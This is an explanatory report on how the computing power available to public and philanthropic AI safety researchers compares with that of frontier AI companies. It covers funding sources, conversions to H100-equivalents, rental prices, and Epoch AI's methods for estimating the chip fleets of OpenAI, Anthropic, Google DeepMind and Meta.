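# How the computing power available to public and philanthropic AI safety research compares with that of frontier AI companies

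## Who supplies compute to safety researchers, and who holds most of it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. Much of the field relies on experiments in which researchers run, test, look inside and retrain AI models. These experiments use computing power, or compute. The companies that build the most capable models have very large amounts of it. Safety researchers in universities, charities and government bodies have far less, which they get from a mix of public programmes, campus machines and donations. Nobody knows exactly how much less, because neither side publishes full accounts of its compute.

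### What the chips do

Nearly all of this compute comes from accelerators, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines as chips designed specifically to speed up data processing for AI tasks. An AI model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, and a computer must do multiplication and addition with them to produce any output. An ordinary processor handles many kinds of work, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs many calculations at the same time, which suits this arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known accelerators. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium.

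Training sets a model's parameters. For a language model, software feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Repeating this over an enormous body of text can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Even so, the final training run often uses less compute than research and experiments do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's stock of AI chips, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that research and experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. Most public figures on the subject start from Epoch AI's work.

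Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question. A single answer needs little compute, but OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI estimates that inference used roughly half of the company's compute in 2025.

Studying a model can require both running it and training it. A researcher who wants to know how often a model deceives its users has to run it thousands of times. To find out which part of its training produced that behavior, the researcher has to train it again, probably several times, changing one thing each time. Larger models also need more hardware, because their parameters must fit in the chips' memory, and a large model can fill several accelerators before it processes any input. The Center for AI Safety, a charity, lends out GPUs for free through its *Compute Cluster*. It says on the cluster's web page that useful safety research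 often requires cutting-edge models, and that the expense and difficulty of running them shut out many researchers outside industry.

### Who uses the chips and who owns them

A frontier developer is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable models. Epoch AI tracks five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five are American companies or divisions of them. China has strong developers too, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

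Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The other three sit inside larger companies and typically receive a share of the parent's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. These figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic may not keep renting, since the same filing says it plans to set up data centres of its own, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

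Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these five held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter.

Those percentages include compute that isn't available for building frontier models. Hyperscalers use their chips in three broad ways, and Epoch AI says it does not know which is the largest. They rent chips to outside customers (except Meta, which has no cloud division), supply their own AI laboratories, and run AI inside older products, such as the systems that choose which advertisements people see. Counting all of Google's chips as Google DeepMind's therefore overstates what DeepMind has. Epoch AI argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that a lot of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the top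 developers, though the top developers' share may grow much larger within a few years.

Developers do not necessarily spend their compute on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a developer divides its chips among three competing uses: serving customers, capability research (work that makes models stronger) and safety research. Chips used for safety neither earn money nor advance the frontier. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded supply. Safety teams inside a developer work close to the largest supply of compute in the field, but they must compete with colleagues for a share of it.

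### Research from outside

External safety research is research on making AI safe by people who do not work for a frontier developer. They include academics, the staff of charities and independent institutes, and government scientists such as those at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British state. The work varies a good deal, and so does its appetite for compute. Some of it is mathematics or philosophy and needs almost none. Three kinds that do need it are these:

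- Examining a model's internals. Researchers record the numbers passing through the model while it handles a piece of text, then look for patterns that correspond to something meaningful, for instance whether the model represents a statement as false while asserting it. The field calls this interpretability.
- Testing for dangerous abilities. Researchers set the model tasks such as breaking into a computer system and measure how often it succeeds. One attempt can involve hundreds of steps, and a reliable success rate takes many attempts.
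- Retraining a model to see how its behaviour changes. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), proposes one such question: can further training improve a model's skill at defending computer systems while barely improving its skill at attacking them?

Interpretability research and most retraining experiments require access to a model's parameters, which several developers keep private. Outside researchers therefore often work on models that anyone can download, and they have to find the chips to run them. Testing a model's abilities is easier for them, because they can send questions to a model running on the company's machines and pay by use.

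Companies have the models and the chips, but one reason not to leave safety research entirely to them is that someone other than a product's maker needs to check claims about it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech (2026)*, a paper on AI and human rights in the European Union, warns that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies say about frontier systems. It argues that formal academic freedom is worth little to a scientist who cannot investigate those systems, though it does not ask for unlimited computing for academics.

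Another answer is that safety research benefits from a variety of researchers. Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety is a matter of error correction, which works best when many capable people can challenge assumptions in the open, as they did in medicine and aviation. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant to a fund for outside researchers. It says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that in many kinds of research, frontier AI companies have no comparative advantage.

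Konwinski grants that restricting access to powerful systems can seem reasonable, since the same systems could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon. OpenAI holds that independent researchers often find it difficult to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute, and it favours them for exploratory and theoretical work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in dividing the work this way, but the Center for AI Safety, which has no such interest, describes the same obstacle. The disagreement is therefore about whether to accept the obstacle or spend money on removing it.

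More compute would not close the whole gap between outside safety researchers and frontier companies, because even a university with ten thousand spare GPUs could not study a model that its developer has not released. *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay, distinguishes insiders, who work for a frontier developer, from outsiders, and predicts that insiders may increasingly have better models to work with.

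### Where outside researchers get their compute

Many academics look first to public programmes, in which governments pay for large shared machines or cloud time and researchers apply for a portion. The American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The British programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of public supercomputers. Both serve science in general, so safety projects compete with projects on proteins and the climate. The UK government has made one exception by committing to guarantee dedicated compute for AISI.

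University clusters are machines that a university buys for its own staff and students. Access is usually easier to get than a national award, but depends on where a person works. Allen and Taufer, professors at two American universities, found that research spending in computing departments was growing unevenly. In the latest year, the threshold for the top tenth of departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while the figures for the bottom tenth and bottom quarter barely moved. They also observe that industry can now build and run systems on a scale few universities can match.

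The remaining source is private giving by charities and companies. A charity may run its own cluster, as the Center for AI Safety does, or offer compute alongside money and office space, as the Foresight Institute does through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. More often it pays salaries and general costs and lets the researchers rent chips themselves. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, to Redwood Research, a nonprofit. It is hard to tell from outside how much of such a grant is spent on compute.

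Companies supply compute to safety researchers in several forms. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers access to chips through local cloud firms, worth $50 million a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Anthropic runs a fellowship that includes compute, which Campus Technology describes in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Companies also give credits, which are prepaid use of their own services. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gave safety researchers free credits, typically $1,000, under its standard usage policies. Such credits pay for real experiments, but the donor still decides which models researchers can use and under what rules, which is awkward if the research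 is meant to check the donor.

### Capacity and allocation

"Compute" can mean installed capacity, which is the stock of chips running on a given date, regardless of who can use them. It can also mean allocated compute, which is the chip time that particular projects receive over a period.

A swimming pool shows the difference between installed capacity and allocation. Suppose a town pool has an installed capacity of eight lanes and opens for 80 hours a week, which makes 640 lane-hours. A swimming club that books two lanes for three hours every Tuesday has an allocation of six lane-hours a week, just under 1 percent of the total. Crediting the club with the whole pool would overstate its allocation by a factor of more than a hundred.

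Computing time can be counted the same way, in GPU-hours instead of lane-hours. One GPU running all year provides 8,760 GPU-hours, so a public machine with 5,000 GPUs could supply at most 43.8 million a year, and somewhat less after repairs and idle time. A safety researcher awarded 10,000 GPU-hours on that machine gets the equivalent of a little over one GPU running all year. Announcements of new supercomputers usually give the number of installed GPUs, not the share available to safety researchers, so comparing that number directly with a company's fleet can be misleading.

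### No official comparison

No government or international body publishes a comparison between the compute of frontier developers and the compute available to external safety research, so any ratio has to rest on estimates, and those for the companies are less certain than they look. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its capacity over time, and it gave the figures in units of electrical power, which Epoch AI converted into chips. For the others, Epoch AI works from financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of individual data centres. It also has to decide what counts as a developer's compute. For example, it can include or exclude the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to run OpenAI or Anthropic models for their own customers, a choice it estimates may change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent.

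That uncertainty matters less than the choice of which quantities to compare. In an example with invented round numbers, a company uses 1,000,000 chips and gives safety research 5 percent of them, a share that Gan assumes in the model's starting scenario and that has not been measured. A public supercomputer has 5,000 chips of the same type and gives safety projects 2 percent of its time, the equivalent of 100 chips running all year.

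| Company figure | Outside figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All chips (1,000,000) | All chips in the public machine (5,000) | 200 to 1 |
| All chips (1,000,000) | Share going to safety projects (100) | 10,000 to 1 |
| Chips for safety research (50,000) | Share going to safety projects (100) | 500 to 1 |
| Chips for safety research (50,000) | All chips in the public machine (5,000) | 10 to 1 |

All four ratios are arithmetically correct. The 200 to 1 figure is the most relevant to whether outsiders could train a frontier model of their own, though it understates the gap because it is calculated as if every other user gave up the machine. The 500 to 1 figure compares only the computing power used for safety work on each side. The 10 to 1 figure is the misleading one, because it leaves customer use and capability research out of the company's total but keeps climate modelling in the public total.

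## Deciding what to count and converting it to one unit

Comparing a company's compute with a researcher's requires four choices about what to count, applied the same way to both sides. It also requires a common unit, because some public machines run on GPUs several generations older than a company's newest. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match a set of chips' combined peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold since 2022, uses the H100 as its reference because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and people can picture a number of chips more easily than a total of operations per second.

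### Four choices

Research capacity is better compared by counting chips by user than by owner, because the user is the one who can run experiments on them and most outside researchers own no chips. Counting by owner is useful for showing who can sell, lend or withhold chips. The two counts can differ greatly even for one company. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus data centres in Tennessee held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which SpaceXAI could use about 1.1 million because SpaceX had rented the rest to Anthropic. Combining a count of SpaceX's chips by owner with a count of Anthropic's by user would include roughly 300,000 H100e twice.

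Either count needs a rule for chips that have left the factory but are not yet running. Epoch AI puts the world's cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, only about 16 million were running by then, and if they take six months, about 12 million. A new public supercomputer should likewise be counted from the day researchers can use it rather than the day it is announced.

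The second choice is between measuring capacity on a date and GPU-hours over a year. Capacity limits how large an experiment a group can start that day, and GPU-hours limit how much work it can finish in the year. Multiplying a fast-growing company's year-end capacity by 8,760 hours overstates its GPU-hours for the year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. At a steady growth rate, its average capacity over a year would be 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 2.2, times its starting capacity. That is 54 percent of its year-end capacity, so the calculation would overstate the year's GPU-hours by about 85 percent.

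The analyst can also count either all of a company's compute or only the part it uses for research and development. The total shows how much compute the company could put into research in an emergency, and the research part shows what its researchers have now. The chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to serve a developer's models fit neither measure because, as Epoch AI points out, the developer may be unable to move them to research.

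Computing power can be counted at peak speed, the most a chip can do on paper, or at achieved speed, which determines how long a real job takes. Achieved speed varies enormously with the job. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a test in which Vera Rubin NVL72, a recent Nvidia system, produced about 48,900 tokens (fragments of words) per second while handling 1,536 requests at once, and about 800 per second while handling five. Course notes by hungchun0201 put achieved speed at typically 30 to 40 percent of peak for language models, but this is a teaching rule of thumb and probably too rough to use in an estimate. Most analysts use peak speed because anyone can look it up. The ratio between safety researchers' computing power and that of frontier companies is still right if both groups fall short of peak by the same proportion.

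### Precision, sparsity and "AI exaflops"

The conversion to H100e is one multiplication:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Chip makers measure speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's H100 chip at 1,979 teraFLOPS for 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

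The number of bits used to store a number is its precision. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 16-bit number 65,536, so fewer bits mean coarser rounding. But a chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits because rounding errors build up, while AI models can use much coarser numbers. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understood that leading developers now use 8-bit numbers widely for both inference and training.

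The choice of precision seldom matters if both chips are measured at the same one, because halving the bit width speeds up both by about the same factor. Epoch AI also uses total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by bit width and is the same for an H100 at 8 bits and at 16.

Sparsity also complicates the conversion. If many of a model's parameters are zero and the zeros follow a regular pattern, an H100 can skip those multiplications and finish in half the time. Nvidia includes this doubling in the AI speeds it lists for the chip and notes in a footnote that they are half as high without it. H100e should always use the speeds without the doubling, called dense speeds, because a model with no such pattern gets no benefit.

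The number 1,979 is therefore ambiguous, because it is both the H100's dense speed at 8 bits and its speed at 16 bits with sparsity. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for the SXM version of the chip. Its last column gives the number of H100s in a machine that its owner advertises at 10 exaFLOPS.

| Precision | Sparsity | One H100 (teraFLOPS) | H100s in a "10 exaFLOPS" machine |
|---|---|---|---|
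| 64-bit | no | 67 | about 149,000 |
| 16-bit | no | 989.5 | about 10,100 |
| 16-bit | yes | 1,979 | about 5,050 |
| 8-bit | no | 1,979 | about 5,050 |
| 8-bit | yes | 3,958 | about 2,530 |

"AI exaflops" in a press release usually refers to one of the lower-precision rows, and the release may not identify which. Suppose the owner of a machine with 2,530 H100s advertises 10 AI exaflops, counting 8-bit operations with sparsity. A reader who divides by the dense speed of 1,979 will get 5,050 H100s, twice the real number. The UK government sets its target for public AI computing in exaflops, so anyone converting that target has to find out which row applies.

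The H100 also comes as a plug-in card, the PCIe version, with about three-quarters of the SXM's speed. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated that the early NAIRR pilot was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. That figure matches a conversion based on the PCIe version, whereas using the SXM version would have given about 3,800.

### Two conversions

The A100, released in 2020, is the generation before the H100. Its dense 16-bit speed is 312 teraFLOPS, about 0.32 times the H100's 989.5, so a university with 1,000 A100s has about 320 H100e.

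Mixing dense and sparse chip speeds is an easy mistake. *Memory-Bound Inference*, by calwoo, has a table listing 312 teraFLOPS for the A100 and 1,979 for the H100, both labeled as 16-bit speeds. The A100 figure is dense but the H100 figure includes sparsity, so dividing the first by the second makes an A100 worth 0.16 of an H100, about half the ratio of their dense speeds.

A GH200 combines one Hopper GPU, the same generation as the H100, with an ordinary processor called Grace. Grace adds almost no AI computing power, so a GH200 counts as about one H100e. The similarly named GB200 uses GPUs from the next generation, Blackwell, and Epoch AI rates each of them at 2.53 H100e.

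| Chip | H100e each |
|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 0.13 |
| A100 (2020) | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 |
| H100, H200, GH200 | 1 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 2.3 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2.53 |

### From capacity and money to GPU-hours

A second formula turns capacity into a year's supply:

Annual GPU-hours = H100e × 8,760 × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of the year that chips spend running jobs. If the university's 1,000 A100s are busy 70 percent of the time (an invented figure), they supply 320 H100-equivalents × 8,760 hours × 0.7, or just under 2 million H100-hours. CSET notes that owners almost never use their hardware fully. Epoch AI does not model utilisation for the companies, so a chip that OpenAI rents but leaves idle still counts as used. Applying a 30 percent discount to the university and none to the company would widen the gap by 43 percent for no good reason.

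For grants and company accounts the starting point is money, and the analyst divides by a price:

GPU-hours = spending ÷ price per GPU-hour

Dividing again by 8,760, the hours in a year, gives the number of chips the money could rent for a full year. The 20,000 H100s that xAI rented from Oracle in 2024 to train Grok 2 would have cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour.

The price is the weak point of this method. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with on-demand capacity (chips rented by the hour without a contract) sold out. Epoch AI described a rise of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices in the first months of 2026, and named Anthropic's and OpenAI's purchases as the most likely cause. A 30 percent rise means a fixed grant buys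 23 percent fewer hours. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks the prices that 75 providers post on their websites, reports that between October 2024 and November 2026 the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest GPUs and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group.

| Date | Price per GPU-hour | What it buys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $3 | H100, one-year contract | Epoch AI |
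| August 2025 | $1.30 | H100, three-year contract | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| November 2026 | $1.60 | Median of a group that includes the H100, H200 and A100, on demand | Sarı |

The last row is lower than the one above it partly because it includes cheaper chips and because the set of providers and listings changes from month to month. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from clouds, marketplaces and contract surveys, designed so that a change in the mix of sellers does not make the index jump.

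Different buyers also pay very different prices. At $2.35 an hour, $1 million runs about 49 H100s for a year. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, so it pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI suggests it may pay under $1 per H100e-hour, in which case $1 million would run at least 114 H100e for a year. Comparing budgets in dollars would miss this advantage. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes these are Blackwell chips worth about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour, nearly double the March contract price. Any 2026 estimate based on spending could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

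### How conversions go wrong

Most large mistakes leave a trace, because they imply something impossible about the machine or the price.

Supercomputing centres often award time in node-hours. A node is one server, and an H100 server typically holds four or eight GPUs, so reading node-hours as GPU-hours understates an award by that factor. The NAIRR awards that CSET analysed were in a mixture of the two units. Comparing the total with the machine's capacity can reveal the mistake. A cluster of 100 nodes with eight GPUs each can provide 876,000 node-hours a year, or about 7 million GPU-hours. If its annual report lists 600,000 "hours" awarded, the cluster was 68 percent allocated if those are node-hours, but under 9 percent if they are GPU-hours. For a busy cluster with a waiting list, only the node-hours reading is believable.

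Contracts and purchases that cover several years cause the opposite error. Meta's deal with the cloud company CoreWeave is worth $14.2 billion and runs to the end of 2031, which Epoch AI converts to $2.3 billion a year. If the full amount were counted as one year's spending, it would pay for about 1.2 million H100e at $1.34 an hour each, more than Epoch AI thinks Meta's frontier division had from all sources at the end of 2025. Even the yearly rate was too high at first, because CoreWeave's accounts imply that Meta was paying at most a third of it in early 2026. Similarly, a university that spends $10 million on GPUs and expects them to last five years has bought $2 million of compute a year, before electricity and staff.

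Counting older chips one for one with newer ones overstates the computing power of public machines. The NAIRR pilot's roughly 29,000 GPUs were equivalent to only about 5,000 H100s, or 0.17 each. Raw counts also understate companies' computing power, because a Blackwell GPU is worth about 2.5 H100s. Comparing chip counts for a machine full of GPUs like the pilot's and a data centre full of Blackwells would understate the gap about fifteenfold. Readers can usually tell how old the chips are from their names or the year the machine opened.

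Even a correct H100e figure leaves some errors, because peak speed leaves out memory. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while it does. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the H200 essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100. DataCrunch, a cloud company, lists the same peak speed for both chips, but gives the H200 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more bandwidth, which is the rate at which data moves in and out of that memory. Both count as one H100e, yet the H200 produced 46 to 61 percent more tokens per second when SemiAnalysis ran versions of the MiniMax language model on each. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, a test with a different model, it produced 79 to 115 percent more.

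Epoch AI has started to measure inference performance separately. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies this index and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. H100e therefore understates the advantage of having the newest chips, at least for inference. For experiments that mostly run models, such as tests for dangerous abilities, the true gap between a company with new chips and a university with old ones is probably wider than the H100e ratio.

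Networks matter most for training large models, because the chips must constantly exchange results. A hundred universities with one eight-GPU H100 server each have 800 H100e in total, as does a single cluster of 100 such servers with fast links, but only the cluster can train one large model efficiently. An analyst can show this difference by reporting how many chips a single project may use at once, alongside the total.

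## Estimating what the frontier companies have

None of the five frontier developers publishes a count of its chips, so analysts have to estimate the total in H100e from what a company discloses or outsiders can find out, such as the electricity its data centres draw, its cloud bill, or the chips on a particular campus. Epoch AI uses all three kinds of evidence. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, it estimates the parent company's chips and then the division's share of them.

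All of these methods need inputs that nobody outside the company knows exactly. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI chooses a range of plausible values for each input. It then picks a value from each range at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (Monte Carlo simulation). The headline estimate is the median result, and the 90 percent interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The interval reflects only the uncertainties its researchers thought to include, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the ranges involve guesswork.

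### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and that it expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting those figures into a number of chips requires knowing which chips OpenAI uses and how much power each one draws.

OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia GPUs on contracts that last for years, so it tends to keep the chips it adds. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added in a given year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales that year, allowing half a quarter to two quarters for installation. In its example, OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. The H100s account for 60 percent of the power Nvidia sold, so OpenAI gets 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s. That is 40,000 chips of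 each kind, or about 53,000 H100e in total.

The real power figures include each GPU's share of its server, plus about 14 percent for the other computing equipment around it.

| Chip | Power per GPU, all included | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 930 watts | about 345 |
| H100 | about 1,450 watts | about 690 |
| GB200 | about 2,090 watts | about 1,210 |

A megawatt of GB200s does about 75 percent more arithmetic than a megawatt of H100s, so any estimate of OpenAI's computing power depends heavily on how many of the newer chips it had by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate for that date is roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. The full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. This is slightly lower partly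 because the 945 figure leaves out OpenAI's remaining A100s.

The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. It could mean the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, known as IT power, or the draw of the whole building including cooling, which is 10 to 70 percent higher. Epoch AI puts 90 percent odds on IT power, partly because the whole-building figure would give just over a million H100e, which it finds surprisingly low. That reason is a little circular, because it uses an expectation about the answer to choose the input, but the cloud bill independently supports the IT power reading.

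Rounding could put OpenAI's figures off by 50 megawatts in either direction, which is 25 percent of the 2023 figure but only 3 percent of the 2025 figure.

Nvidia's accounts offer a loose check on the 1.74 million figure. The company told investors that "one AI research and deployment company," almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers in the year to January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 1.74 million would be about 13 percent of that total. That share is large enough for Nvidia to mention, but its wording is too vague to confirm the figure.

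### Checking against the cloud bill

The spending method estimates a company's computing power from its spending on computing. OpenAI, for example, reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A fast-growing company's year-end fleet is well above its average for the year, so the method uses an estimate of the annual rate of spending on December 31. Dividing that rate by the price per H100e-hour and by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the year-end fleet in H100e.

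Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Anthropic was renting about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Anthropic's reported compute bills were $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025, and a curve through both puts its spending at the turn of the year at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year. The estimate divides that rate by a rental price of $1.95 per H100e-hour.

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the same method gives 1.64 million H100e (interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), which is within 6 percent of the power estimate. One method starts from watts and the other from dollars, and they share few inputs, so the agreement is good evidence that both are roughly right.

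For the end of 2024, the cloud bill implies 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), while the power figure implies 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). Epoch AI trusts the power figure more because OpenAI disclosed its capacity on that date, whereas the spending rate has to be estimated from a yearly total. That rate was about $10 billion a year if OpenAI's spending grew steadily, but it was lower, and so was the number of chips, if most of the growth came later in 2025.

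The price could also explain the gap. At $10 billion a year, the two methods agree if OpenAI was paying about $3 per H100e-hour. That was the going rate for a one-year H100 contract in 2023. New contracts had fallen to the low $2s by 2024, but a company still on 2023 contracts could easily have been paying the old price. By the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of OpenAI's chips were less than a year old, so old contracts would have distorted the result much less. If spending grew steadily, it was about $24 billion a year by then, and a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour gives the 1.64 million estimate. This explanation fits the numbers, but the contracts are not public.

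### Anthropic

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 starts from a figure in an OpenAI memo. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had a reason to understate the figure, since it was presenting its infrastructure to investors as an advantage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. Epoch AI allows for this by using a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

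Anthropic's computing power can't be estimated from Nvidia's sales mix, because the company also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's and Google's chips both provide about 977 H100e per megawatt, while Trainium2 provides 754. Assuming that Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's power, Epoch estimates an average of 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the median only from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e.

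The cloud bills are harder to reconcile with the power estimates. Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025, but OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power at about 75 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations. Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, its Amazon and Google chips may be cheaper to rent, its chips may deliver less computing per watt, or the two spending figures may follow different accounting rules. Any of these would explain some of the gap, and all of them could be true.

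The campus method gives a minimum that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Amazon built Project Rainier, a group of data centres, largely for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site in Mississippi held about 200,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably the main user there, though Epoch AI is less sure of that. Together the two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rents elsewhere. This is consistent with a total above a million, so OpenAI's memo was probably roughly right.

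### Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs

For these two divisions, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each parent company has bought, subtracts those still being delivered or installed, and multiplies the remainder by the division's share.

| Step (medians, end of 2025) | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|
| H100e the parent owns | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
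| Share installed and running | 69% | 74% |
| H100e running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| Division's share | 46% | 52% |
| Division's H100e from the parent | 1.58 million | 892,000 |
| H100e rented from cloud companies | none modelled | 91,000 |
| Total | 1.58 million | 996,000 |

(The Meta column doesn't add up exactly because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.)

The division's share of the company's compute is the weakest part of the estimate in both columns. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, but it isn't clear whether that refers to power, money or computing speed. The split also doesn't show DeepMind's share, because businesses that use its Gemini models are Google Cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took about 35 percent of the cloud half and that DeepMind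 took about 57 percent of the internal half, which it shares with advertising, search, maps and other products.

SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40 percent of all Google's compute. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with the half-and-half split, because adding the Gemini features in Google's consumer products could push DeepMind past 50 percent of the total, leaving nothing for Google's other internal uses. DeepMind's interval, from 1.01 to 2.55 million, is the widest of the five in absolute terms, which is probably appropriate.

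For Meta, the competing use is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Analysts speaking on a podcast in mid-2025 thought these took 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the AI division. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but the AI division could still get most of the AI spending, because the core business also spends money on things other than AI. For example, if 70 percent of capital spending went on AI and 51 percent went to the core business, the 30 percent not spent on AI would all belong to the core business. Recommender systems would then need only 21 percent of the total, less than a third of the AI spending. Epoch AI calls its own range for Meta's split, 33 to 80 percent, "pretty rough," and the final interval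 runs from 606,000 to 1.64 million.

### SpaceXAI

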